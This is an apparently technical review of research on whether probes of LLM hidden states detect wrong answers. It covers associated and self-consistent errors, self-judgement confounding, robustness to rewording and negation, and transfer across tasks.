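*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some errors come from the same process as right answers. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, so a model may say that Obama was born in Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association also leads the model to say that Obama studied in Chicago, which the paper counts as correct. (Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere. The paper's mistake doesn't affect its experiments, which used other kinds of fact.) The paper contrasts these answers with those of a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland.

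To sort real errors into these two kinds, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token position to another. With attention from the subject's name blocked, the model has to produce its answer without what it has retrieved about that person. They then measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities, from P to Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

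JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the answer depends more on the name. An error counted as associated if its JS was above the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

The prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs of the probe on the last token's hidden state and of two simpler predictors:

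| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe did much worse on associated errors even though they were the only errors in its training set. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, at 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true.

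I think the qualifier "mainly" matters somewhat, since 0.69 is well above chance and answer probability gave no signal. However, the sorting rule could have raised the probe's score. Every associated error has a divergence above the average for right answers, while many right answers fall below that average. If half of them do, a probe could reach 0.75 just by treating heavy reliance on the name as a sign of error. This effect is probably small. Answer probability and popularity tend to rise with reliance on the name, so a large effect should have made both visibly higher for associated errors than for right answers, but they were about the same.

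A fine-tuned model can draw on more of its own computation than a probe can, so Cheang and colleagues also trained models to refuse instead of giving wrong answers. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It refused about the same share (29.5%) of prompts it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for prompts that had led to them only to 33%. The models were trained for only one pass over 2,000 examples, so more training might have worked better.

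Associated errors are more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three popularity groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors on obscure people and 29% on famous ones. A probe tested mostly on obscure people will look better than it would be in a product whose users mostly ask about famous ones.

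An overall AUROC can also hide poor performance on one kind of error. For a fixed score, it is the average of the AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. Associated errors were 16% of LLaMA's errors, so a probe that matched both results in the table would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. A single probe probably can't match both. When Cheang and colleagues included both kinds of error in the training set, AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

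Both of their models were base models, so wrong answers can resemble right ones internally even without tuning. An internal signal that tuning left intact could already have had this weakness beforehand.

### Errors that a model repeats

Correct answers are usually also consistent. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers a question. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that the model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. On science and trivia questions, other errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Detectors may therefore face a higher share of self-consistent errors in larger models.

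For each model, they compared detectors on two datasets, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent, keeping the number of errors and right answers the same. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Self-judgement | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
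| Answer probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |

Semantic entropy had to fail here because it treats any answer the model always repeats as certain. The probe's score dropped by between 0.06 and 0.14, but the probe still beat self-judgement in all eight comparisons. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model's own hidden states don't carry enough signal to detect these errors. Their results seem to me to support the weaker claim that the signal is harder to find there.

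A second model's hidden states helped detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and averaged its score with the original probe's, using weights chosen on validation data. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the original probe scored 0.825, and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states. Because the larger models read the answers, these results are evidence about the larger models' knowledge, not about uncertainty inside Qwen2.5-7B.

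Wang provides the best evidence that probes can still work when the output looks confident. On the FinQA questions where all eight resampled answers agreed with the original, the probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, only slightly below their 0.76 to 0.79 on all answers. The best single output signal, out of token probabilities and self-judgement, had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62. The probes' scores also remained correlated with correctness (0.23 to 0.38) after Wang controlled for every measure of confidence. The probes were particularly good at detecting answers with the wrong sign and answers where the model found the right figures but combined them wrongly.

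So Wang's probes weren't just detecting confidence or self-judgement. They may still have been detecting something about the question, such as its difficulty, since probes applied before the model wrote anything did nearly as well on these answers. Passing a conflict test for confidence doesn't rule this out, so question difficulty needs a separate test.

A model can also make confident errors about facts it has learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) identified facts that a model consistently gave correctly when asked directly, then tried other prompts with the same meaning until some produced wrong answers. Confident errors occurred in 9% to 43% of cases, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models. A probe that detects whether the model has learned the fact would give these wrong answers high scores. Gekhman and colleagues' knowledge-aware training is meant to keep probes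 from doing this. Probes that Simhi and colleagues trained on such errors reduced them more than general methods did, but only by 1% to 5%.

### Separating confidence from correctness inside the model

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find parts of the hidden state that respond to correctness alone. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They ran multiple-choice questions through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and treated the quarter of questions with the lowest output entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They looked for uncertainty features by comparing uncertain right answers with confident right ones, and for error features by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones.

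In Llama, 700 features were more active only in the first comparison, 255 only in the second, and 102 in both. This separation depends on the cutoff between confident and uncertain, which weakens what otherwise looks like decent evidence for a separate error signal. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features kept that classification (16.4% for Gemma), and most of the others became mixed. The mixed features were much more stable, with 90.2% of Llama's keeping their classification. Just three of them predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79.

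The uncertainty features also showed much larger differences than the error features. Some uncertainty features differed between their two groups by more than six standard deviations, while no error feature differed by more than 0.8. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because Patel and colleagues defined uncertainty by the model's output, which the model computes from its hidden states, and then compared the most and least uncertain cases. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Still, a classifier trained on correctness labels will find the uncertainty signal more easily than the error signal, and uncertainty predicts correctness on most ordinary data.

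### Wrong answers the model endorses

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied the conflict test to self-judgement in four instruction-tuned models. The models solved mathematics problems and named the actor who played a given film character, answering each question eight times. For each question that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, Lu randomly drew one right and one wrong answer. In a separate turn, the model said yes or no to whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to one of the two verdicts for both answers.

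This produces four cells:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

Lu read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request for a verdict. Writing μ for the average hidden state in a cell, Lu computed two directions:

judgement direction: j = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness direction: c = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

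The judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers with correctness held fixed, and the correctness direction is the difference between right and wrong answers with the verdict held fixed. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference between right endorsed answers and wrong rejected ones, so it mixes correctness with judgement.

The test uses only cell B, which holds correct answers the model rejected, and cell C, which holds wrong answers it endorsed. A direction that follows correctness should score B above C, and a direction that follows judgement should score C above B. Lu computed the directions on one subject, applied them unchanged to the other, and averaged the results over the middle-to-late layers.

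Lu also tested an ordinary difference-of-means probe for correctness, built without the verdicts. Each question contributed one right and one wrong answer, so question difficulty cancels out of the probe's direction. In the table, the "correctness labels only" column gives the chance that this probe scores a wrong endorsed answer above a right rejected one. The other columns give each direction's AUROC for the variable it is named after.

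| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels only | Judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
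| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The probe fitted on correctness labels alone usually ranked wrong endorsed answers above right rejected ones in all eight transfers, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The judgement direction still tracked the model's judgement across subjects, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had AUROCs for correctness of only 0.167 to 0.441, so it too usually favoured the wrong answer that the model endorsed.

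It may seem odd that the correctness direction follows judgement, when Lu computed it by holding judgement fixed. The reason is that holding judgement fixed doesn't make the two directions perpendicular. Subtracting the formulas gives j − c = μ_C − μ_B, which is exactly the average change in hidden state from a right rejected answer to a wrong endorsed one. The correctness direction scores this change as

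c · (μ_C − μ_B) = c · j − c · c

If c and j are perpendicular, c · j is 0, and right answers the model rejected score higher on average than wrong answers it endorsed, as they should. If j points partly the same way as c and is long enough, c · j exceeds c · c and the order reverses. This reversal is the geometric version of the earlier invented probe, which gives one point for correctness and two for endorsement.

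The rest of Lu's data fits this account. When Lu used all four cells and compared answers to the same question, scores from the transferred correctness direction increased with correctness (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23), but increased more with endorsement (0.35 to 0.69). The direction therefore carries some information about correctness, but endorsement outweighs it when the two conflict.

The change of subject doesn't fully explain the low scores either. When Lu fitted the correctness direction on some questions from a subject and tested it on others from the same subject, it scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on mathematics, where it scored 0.693. That same direction scored 0.222 on films, so whatever it captured about correctness in mathematics did not transfer.

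Several simpler explanations don't account for the gap between the judgement and correctness directions. The judgement direction still scored higher in all eight transfers after Lu adjusted for the likelihood and length of each answer, and neither random directions nor directions computed from shuffled labels reproduced the gap. Lu also applied the directions to MMLU and to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judgement direction scored above 0.5 in all 16 combinations of model, source and target, and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all 16, though five of its intervals included chance. For both datasets, Lu inserted answer options rather than using answers the models had written.

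### How far Lu's result reaches

Lu's sample is unlike ordinary use because it leaves out every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and every pair with a hesitant verdict. For OLMo, only 362 of 5,549 mathematics problems remained. In the final samples, correctness and self-judgement conflicted in 25% to 45% of answers, depending on the model and subject, which is probably much more than in normal output. The result shows what these directions do when the two conflict, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

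Qwen2.5-14B confidently rejected 72% of its right answers about films, and most conflicts in that sample are of this kind. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, most conflicts are wrong answers that the model endorsed. Both samples show the same pattern, which is encouraging for Lu's account, but only the mathematics sample resembles the overconfidence that the retained-calibration claim is about. A yes may also reflect fluency, familiarity or a habit of agreeing rather than an assessment of the answer.

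All four models have at most 14 billion parameters, and all three directions are differences between means. A fitted probe isn't limited in this way. From Lu's own two directions one could construct

w = c − [(c · j) / (j · j)] j

which removes the part of c that lies along j. This direction scores right rejected answers above wrong endorsed ones on average unless c and j are parallel. Lu made no such adjustment, so it isn't known whether it would work on new questions, let alone on new subjects. A logistic probe trained on enough conflict cases might find something similar by itself, but one trained on ordinary data has little reason to, because conflicts are rare there and following endorsement costs it little.

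There is some evidence that fitted probes do better. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers to the same question much more accurately than the model's self-judgement did, and Wang's and Tan and colleagues' probes beat self-judgement on confident errors. These results would be hard to explain, though not impossible, if the probes only tracked the model's endorsement of an answer. A single yes-or-no probability is a noisy measure of whatever leads the model to endorse an answer, and a probe might measure the same thing more precisely. The reported results don't show how any of these probes ranks wrong answers the model endorses against right answers it rejects, which would settle the question for that probe.

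### Consequences for overconfidence

An overconfident model endorses too many of its wrong answers. A probe that tracks endorsement gives those answers high scores, so it misses the errors it was meant to expose.

Calibration won't reveal the problem. In the invented sample of 1,000 answers, 600 of the 650 endorsed answers are right, as are 50 of the 350 rejected ones. A probe that uses only the model's verdict would learn from the labels to output 0.92 for endorsed answers and 0.14 for rejected ones, which gives an ECE of 0. Treating the model's own yes and no as probabilities of 1 and 0 gives an ECE of 0.10. The probe seems to have recovered calibrated uncertainty that the model failed to express, but its only information about each answer is the verdict. It also gives each of the 50 wrong endorsed answers a 92% chance of being right.

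Now suppose that tuning makes the model endorse half of the wrong answers it used to reject. The model then endorses 800 answers, of which 600 are right, and rejects 200, of which 50 are right. A probe refitted on the new labels outputs 0.75 for endorsed answers and 0.25 for rejected ones, and its ECE is still 0. Its AUROC, however, drops from 0.89 to 0.68 because the model's verdicts, the probe's only source of information, have become less informative. A researcher who checked only calibration would conclude that tuning had left the internal signal intact.

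Lu's experiment doesn't show that this happens in practice, because it included no base models and did not measure calibration. But it does give a reason to test a probe on wrong answers that the tuned model endorses before accepting the probe as evidence that the model has retained calibration. These answers should come from the model's ordinary output, and the probe should give them clearly lower probabilities than right answers that the model endorses just as confidently.

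## Rewording the questions and answers

"Who wrote *Emma*?" and "*Emma* is a novel by which author?" are two wordings of the same question. If a model answers "Jane Austen" to both, a probe that detects correctness should give the two answers about the same score, but a probe that relies on the wording of its training questions may score them differently. To test for this reliance, researchers change the wording, format or language while keeping the meaning, apply the frozen probe to the new hidden states, and compare its AUROC with its AUROC on the original wording.

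A drop can have two quite different causes. Suppose hidden states consist of only two numbers and, in the original wording, cluster around (1, 0) for right answers and (−1, 0) for wrong ones. A probe trained on them learns to read the first number. If the reworded answers cluster around (0, 1) and (0, −1), the frozen probe's AUROC falls to about 0.5, although right and wrong are as far apart as before. A refitted probe would learn to read the second number and separate them. But if rewording moves both clusters to (0, 0), a refitted probe fails too. Researchers therefore need both probes to interpret a drop:

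| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| holds up | holds up | the signal survives the rewording |
| drops | holds up | the probe's direction no longer fits |
| drops | drops | right and wrong have become harder to separate |

### When the direction no longer fits

The clearest example is negation, which tests the same facts but isn't strictly a rewording because it reverses whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them without retraining to ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated statements, meaning that false statements almost always scored higher than true ones. A probe would do this if it detected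 whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". Probes trained on negated statements separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly by the early to middle layers, and the original probes also worked from the middle layers on.

Supervised fine-tuning can change how well a probe generalises to negated statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) ran a similar test on OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 8B, measuring separation by d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when the order is reversed. In the two base models, probes trained on simple statements scored −1.28 and −1.43 on negated ones, although probes trained on the negated statements themselves had an AUROC of 1. After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained on simple statements scored +0.69 and +3.05 on negated ones. This fits the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that whether a probe generalises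 across negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

A change of format can have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues put each statement after the question "Is the following correct?" and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, and the old probes' AUROC dropped sharply at some layers. Directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other, so the presence of an instruction seems to matter more than its exact words. (An instruction also gives the model something new to do, so this goes a little beyond rewording.)

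Results across languages also mostly suggest that the problem lies in the direction the probe learns. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found that detectors trained on English performed significantly worse in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, while training on all five languages together nearly restored same-language performance. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, found that performance fell when detectors were transferred between English and Arabic in all six models they tested, though their detector used summaries of the model's internal states and token probabilities, not raw hidden states.

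If a probe fails on reworded questions only because its direction doesn't transfer, the model's hidden states still contain information about correctness. But choosing the right probe then requires knowing how the question was worded, which fits poorly with the strong form of the retained-calibration claim. If the model represented its uncertainty as one quantity, the same probe should work for every phrasing.

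### When right and wrong become harder to separate

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the other kind of failure. They used ten models and four datasets of true and false statements or question–answer pairs, which they altered in five ways:

- typos, with one to five character changes
- stray punctuation, as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
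- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation

They trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token, and also asked each model whether the statement was correct. They trained and tested new probes on each altered dataset, so their results show how separable true and false statements are, but not how well a probe would do without retraining.

To measure how unfamiliar the wording was, they used perplexity:

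perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OLMo's training data is public, and its perplexity was higher on datasets whose six-word sequences were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69), so perplexity is a reasonable measure of familiarity.

They then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means that AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar. These are the slopes for the neural-network probe, with standard errors:

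| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.19 | −0.05 ± 0.08 | +0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | −0.44 ± 0.14 | −0.17 ± 0.21 | +0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −2.22 ± 0.92 | −1.77 ± 0.75 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |
| OLMo-7B, base | −1.45 ± 0.18 | −0.45 ± 0.13 | −0.47 ± 0.15 | −0.40 ± 0.17 |
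| OLMo-7B, tuned | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.38 ± 0.09 | −0.50 ± 0.19 | −0.49 ± 0.24 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on True-False, a set of simple factual statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was negative for most models and datasets. The two versions of OLMo had nearly the same slopes, so tuning doesn't seem to have changed how robustly true and false statements can be separated in that model.

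The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope is a correlation and can't go below −1. Each model's slope is also based on that model's own perplexity, so if typos raise one model's perplexity far more than another's, the first model's slope may be flatter even if both models' AUROCs fall equally. I wouldn't conclude from the table that the 70B model's knowledge is more brittle than the 8B model's.

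The slopes near zero have the same problem. For Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. The representation could be extremely robust, but a probe that started at chance would also give a flat line. Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for a related reason, since its original AUROC was only 0.59 and had little room to fall.

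Haller and colleagues refitted their probes on Llama-3.1-8B and found that negation left the AUROC of both unchanged. Negation didn't raise perplexity either, though the model did get worse at judging whether statements were correct. Poulis and colleagues kept their probes frozen, and these reversed on negated statements in the same model. Together, the results show that a probe's original direction fails under negation, although correct and incorrect statements remain separable. Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so rewording can worsen a probe's performance even when the text isn't unusual for the model.

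The method may also explain part of the drop in separability. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so a different layer might have preserved more of the signal. Severe typos or poor translation may also make a statement unclear. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, AUROC still fell at a similar rate (slope −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions). But the model had answered those questions in their original wording. It may have got many of the altered ones wrong, and its hidden states would then be expected to be less separable.

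### A near-perfect probe that fails on paraphrases

The most dramatic drop comes from Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari made two versions of each of five models, with between 1.4 and 9 billion parameters. One version was fine-tuned on right answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the two versions' hidden states with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then tested the same directions on 106 questions reworded in three ways:

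| Model | Word substitutions | New sentence structure | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three runs) | 0.550–0.570 | 0.550–0.568 | 0.551–0.571 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the questions. I'm sceptical, because the same probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 on MMLU for four of the models and 0.913 for Pythia, even though MMLU questions share far less wording with the training questions than paraphrases do. Swapping a few words also harmed the probes about as much as translating the whole question into another language and back, whereas a probe that depends on wording should be harmed less when less of the wording changes.

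A change in the models is a more likely explanation. Zolfaghari notes that the original computing environment was lost, so the fine-tuned weights in the paraphrase test may have had a different configuration. That could matter a great deal, because probes can detect differences from fine-tuning that have nothing to do with honesty. They distinguished two versions trained on random data unrelated to honesty with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Running the original wording of the 106 questions through the same weights would show whether the paraphrases caused the drop.

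Even if they did, the result would have limited bearing on correctness probes, because Zolfaghari's probe learned to distinguish between two fine-tuned models rather than between one model's right and wrong answers.

### A probe that survives an added phrase

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a much better result, an AUROC of 0.926, for a probe on Qwen2-7B. They trained it on TruthfulQA's right and wrong answers, then tested it on answers to unseen questions with an opening phrase added, such as "The answer is:", "To be precise" or "Simply put".

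The paper compares this with 0.998 and reports a 7.2% degradation, but 0.998 is the probe's score on its own training answers. On unseen questions in the original wording, Cho and colleagues' probes for this model scored between 0.91 and 0.94. So nearly all of the apparent drop comes from moving to new questions, and the added phrases lower the score little, if at all.

These phrases are a very mild change, though. The question stays the same, and so does every word of the answer, including the last token, where the probe reads the hidden state. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how little such phrases alter. In Qwen3-8B, hidden states for an answer introduced by three different phrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. (Hidden states from unrelated texts can also be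 quite similar, so this is only a rough guide.)

Cho and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the probe doesn't depend on how an answer begins, but not that it would still work on reworded questions, let alone on the typos and translations that Haller and colleagues used. The answers Cho and colleagues used also came from the dataset rather than from the model. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, a related detector's AUROC was 0.957 on supplied answers and only 0.688 on answers the model generated itself.

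### Choosing the rewordings and checking the answers

I'd start with several paraphrases of each question that vary the words and sentence structure, as users do. Changing the format or translating the question into a language the model handles well is a useful harder test. I'd treat typos and stray punctuation as stress tests. Negated statements need separate results because their labels reverse. The probe should not have been trained on any of the test questions, and researchers should run the original wording through the same procedure.

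Someone also has to check that the new wording keeps the original meaning. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translated its French and Amharic items back into English, compared them with the originals by hand, and found an initial translation accuracy of 96%. For paraphrases, a person can read a random sample and discard any that change the answer.

Rewording a question may change the model's answer even when the question's meaning stays the same. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found paraphrases that made a model fail on questions it had answered correctly, and these were not noticeably longer or grammatically more complex than harmless ones. Researchers therefore have to generate and grade new answers for each wording. If they reuse the old labels, they may count the probe's prediction as an error when it correctly marks a new answer as wrong.

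This effect can be large in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) took probes trained on English or Hindi and applied them, without retraining, to Hinglish questions about supplied passages. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.99. The share of answers marked right fell from 86% in English to 24% in Hinglish for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 61% to under 1% for Mistral-7B. Singh graded the new answers rather than reusing the old labels, but a rate below 1% is suspicious when the passage contains the answer. The grader counted words shared with the answer key, so it may have rejected right answers written in a different language or script from the key, and a probe could easily detect that difference. The Hinglish questions were also altered copies of the Hindi ones, so the Hindi-trained probes had already been trained on the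 same questions in another form.

Once the new answers are graded, it helps to divide the questions by whether rewording changed the model's correctness. Where the model is right under both wordings or wrong under both, the frozen probe's AUROC should stay about the same. The baseline should be the original-wording AUROC on these same questions, because questions with stable outcomes may be easier to classify. A probe that only detects topic or difficulty can pass this test, since rewording changes neither.

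The questions whose outcome changed are more revealing. For each one, the probe should score the right answer above the wrong one, and detecting the topic can't help it do so. The new wording might still raise or lower every score. If every reworded version scores lower, the probe will succeed on all the questions that went from right to wrong and fail on all those that went from wrong to right. Averaging the two groups' success rates with equal weight gives such a probe 50%, which is chance.

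## Moving the probe to a new task or domain

A new task may require a different kind of processing, such as working through a calculation instead of recalling a name, whereas rewording a question leaves the requested fact unchanged. Anyone who uses a probe to catch errors will eventually apply it to questions unlike those it was trained on. The strong form of the retained-calibration claim suggests that one frozen probe should keep working in this case, as with rewording.

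### What the angle between two probes implies

Researchers often explain failed transfer by the angle between two probes' weights. In the simplest case, the hidden states of right and wrong answers form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres δ apart. The best probe reads along the line that joins the centres. For a probe at an angle θ to that line, the average scores of right and wrong answers differ by only δ cos θ, while the scores within each class still have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a random right answer's score and a random wrong answer's score therefore has mean δ cos θ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

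AUROC = Φ(δ cos θ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With δ = 2:

| cos θ | Angle | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.76 |
| 0.31 | 72° | 0.67 |
| 0.16 | 81° | 0.59 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 |
| −0.16 | 99° | 0.41 |

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check of the Gaussian formula in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They scored about 2,000 answers to science questions along a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Right answers scored 0.034 higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.048 in each class. From these values, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.691, and the measured value was 0.693. The scores along this direction therefore fit the formula's assumptions, but the result doesn't test whether hidden states spread equally in all directions.

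*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states with 8,192 numbers varied along fewer than 200 effective dimensions. This can make the angle between two probes' weights a very misleading measure of how similarly they score answers. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Probe A adds them, and probe B subtracts the second from the first. Their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. But the second number hardly varies, so the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.98 and rank answers almost identically.

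Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave open why the relationship is so close to linear, but there is a possible explanation under the Gaussian model. If the test dataset's own probe is nearly the best possible, the weighted cosine is proportional to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels, and AUROC rises almost linearly with that correlation over most of its range.

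However, the weighted cosine can't predict transfer to an unlabelled task, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that task. Anyone with the labels to train that probe could instead measure the frozen probe's AUROC on the task, which is better evidence of transfer than either cosine.

### Transfer between kinds of question

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on three tuned models' own answers to questions from seven datasets and tested each probe on the other six. Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but the biology and school mathematics datasets were much more isolated. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had one above 0.7.

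"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60° and would still give an AUROC of 0.76 in the table above. The cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new dataset. Azizian and colleagues add that sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, used largely different numbers in the hidden state for different tasks. This is weak evidence of separate signals, because when several numbers carry the same information, sparse fitting tends to keep one and drop the rest, and two probes can keep different ones.

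Armstrong and colleagues found smaller cosines between the directions for different datasets and, in some cases, better transfer. They computed each direction from 50 of a dataset's questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from that of the right option, then averaged these differences across questions. They compared the directions for ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA in five tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17.

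The ARC direction was then used to choose among answer options in other datasets. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between the ARC and biology directions had an absolute value below 0.16, yet the ARC direction chose the right biology answer 20.4 percentage points more often than the model's own option probabilities did. The biology direction gave no improvement. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction raised the accuracy of three small models by 5 to 13 points, far less than the 38 to 45 points from TruthfulQA's own direction. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a natural continuation of a text, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points.

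Noise probably explains part of the contrast between small cosines and good transfer. Let s be the length of the average difference vector divided by the typical spread of one of its d numbers. Even if the true direction is the same, two averages from separate sets of N questions should have a cosine of at most about

1 − d/(N · s²)

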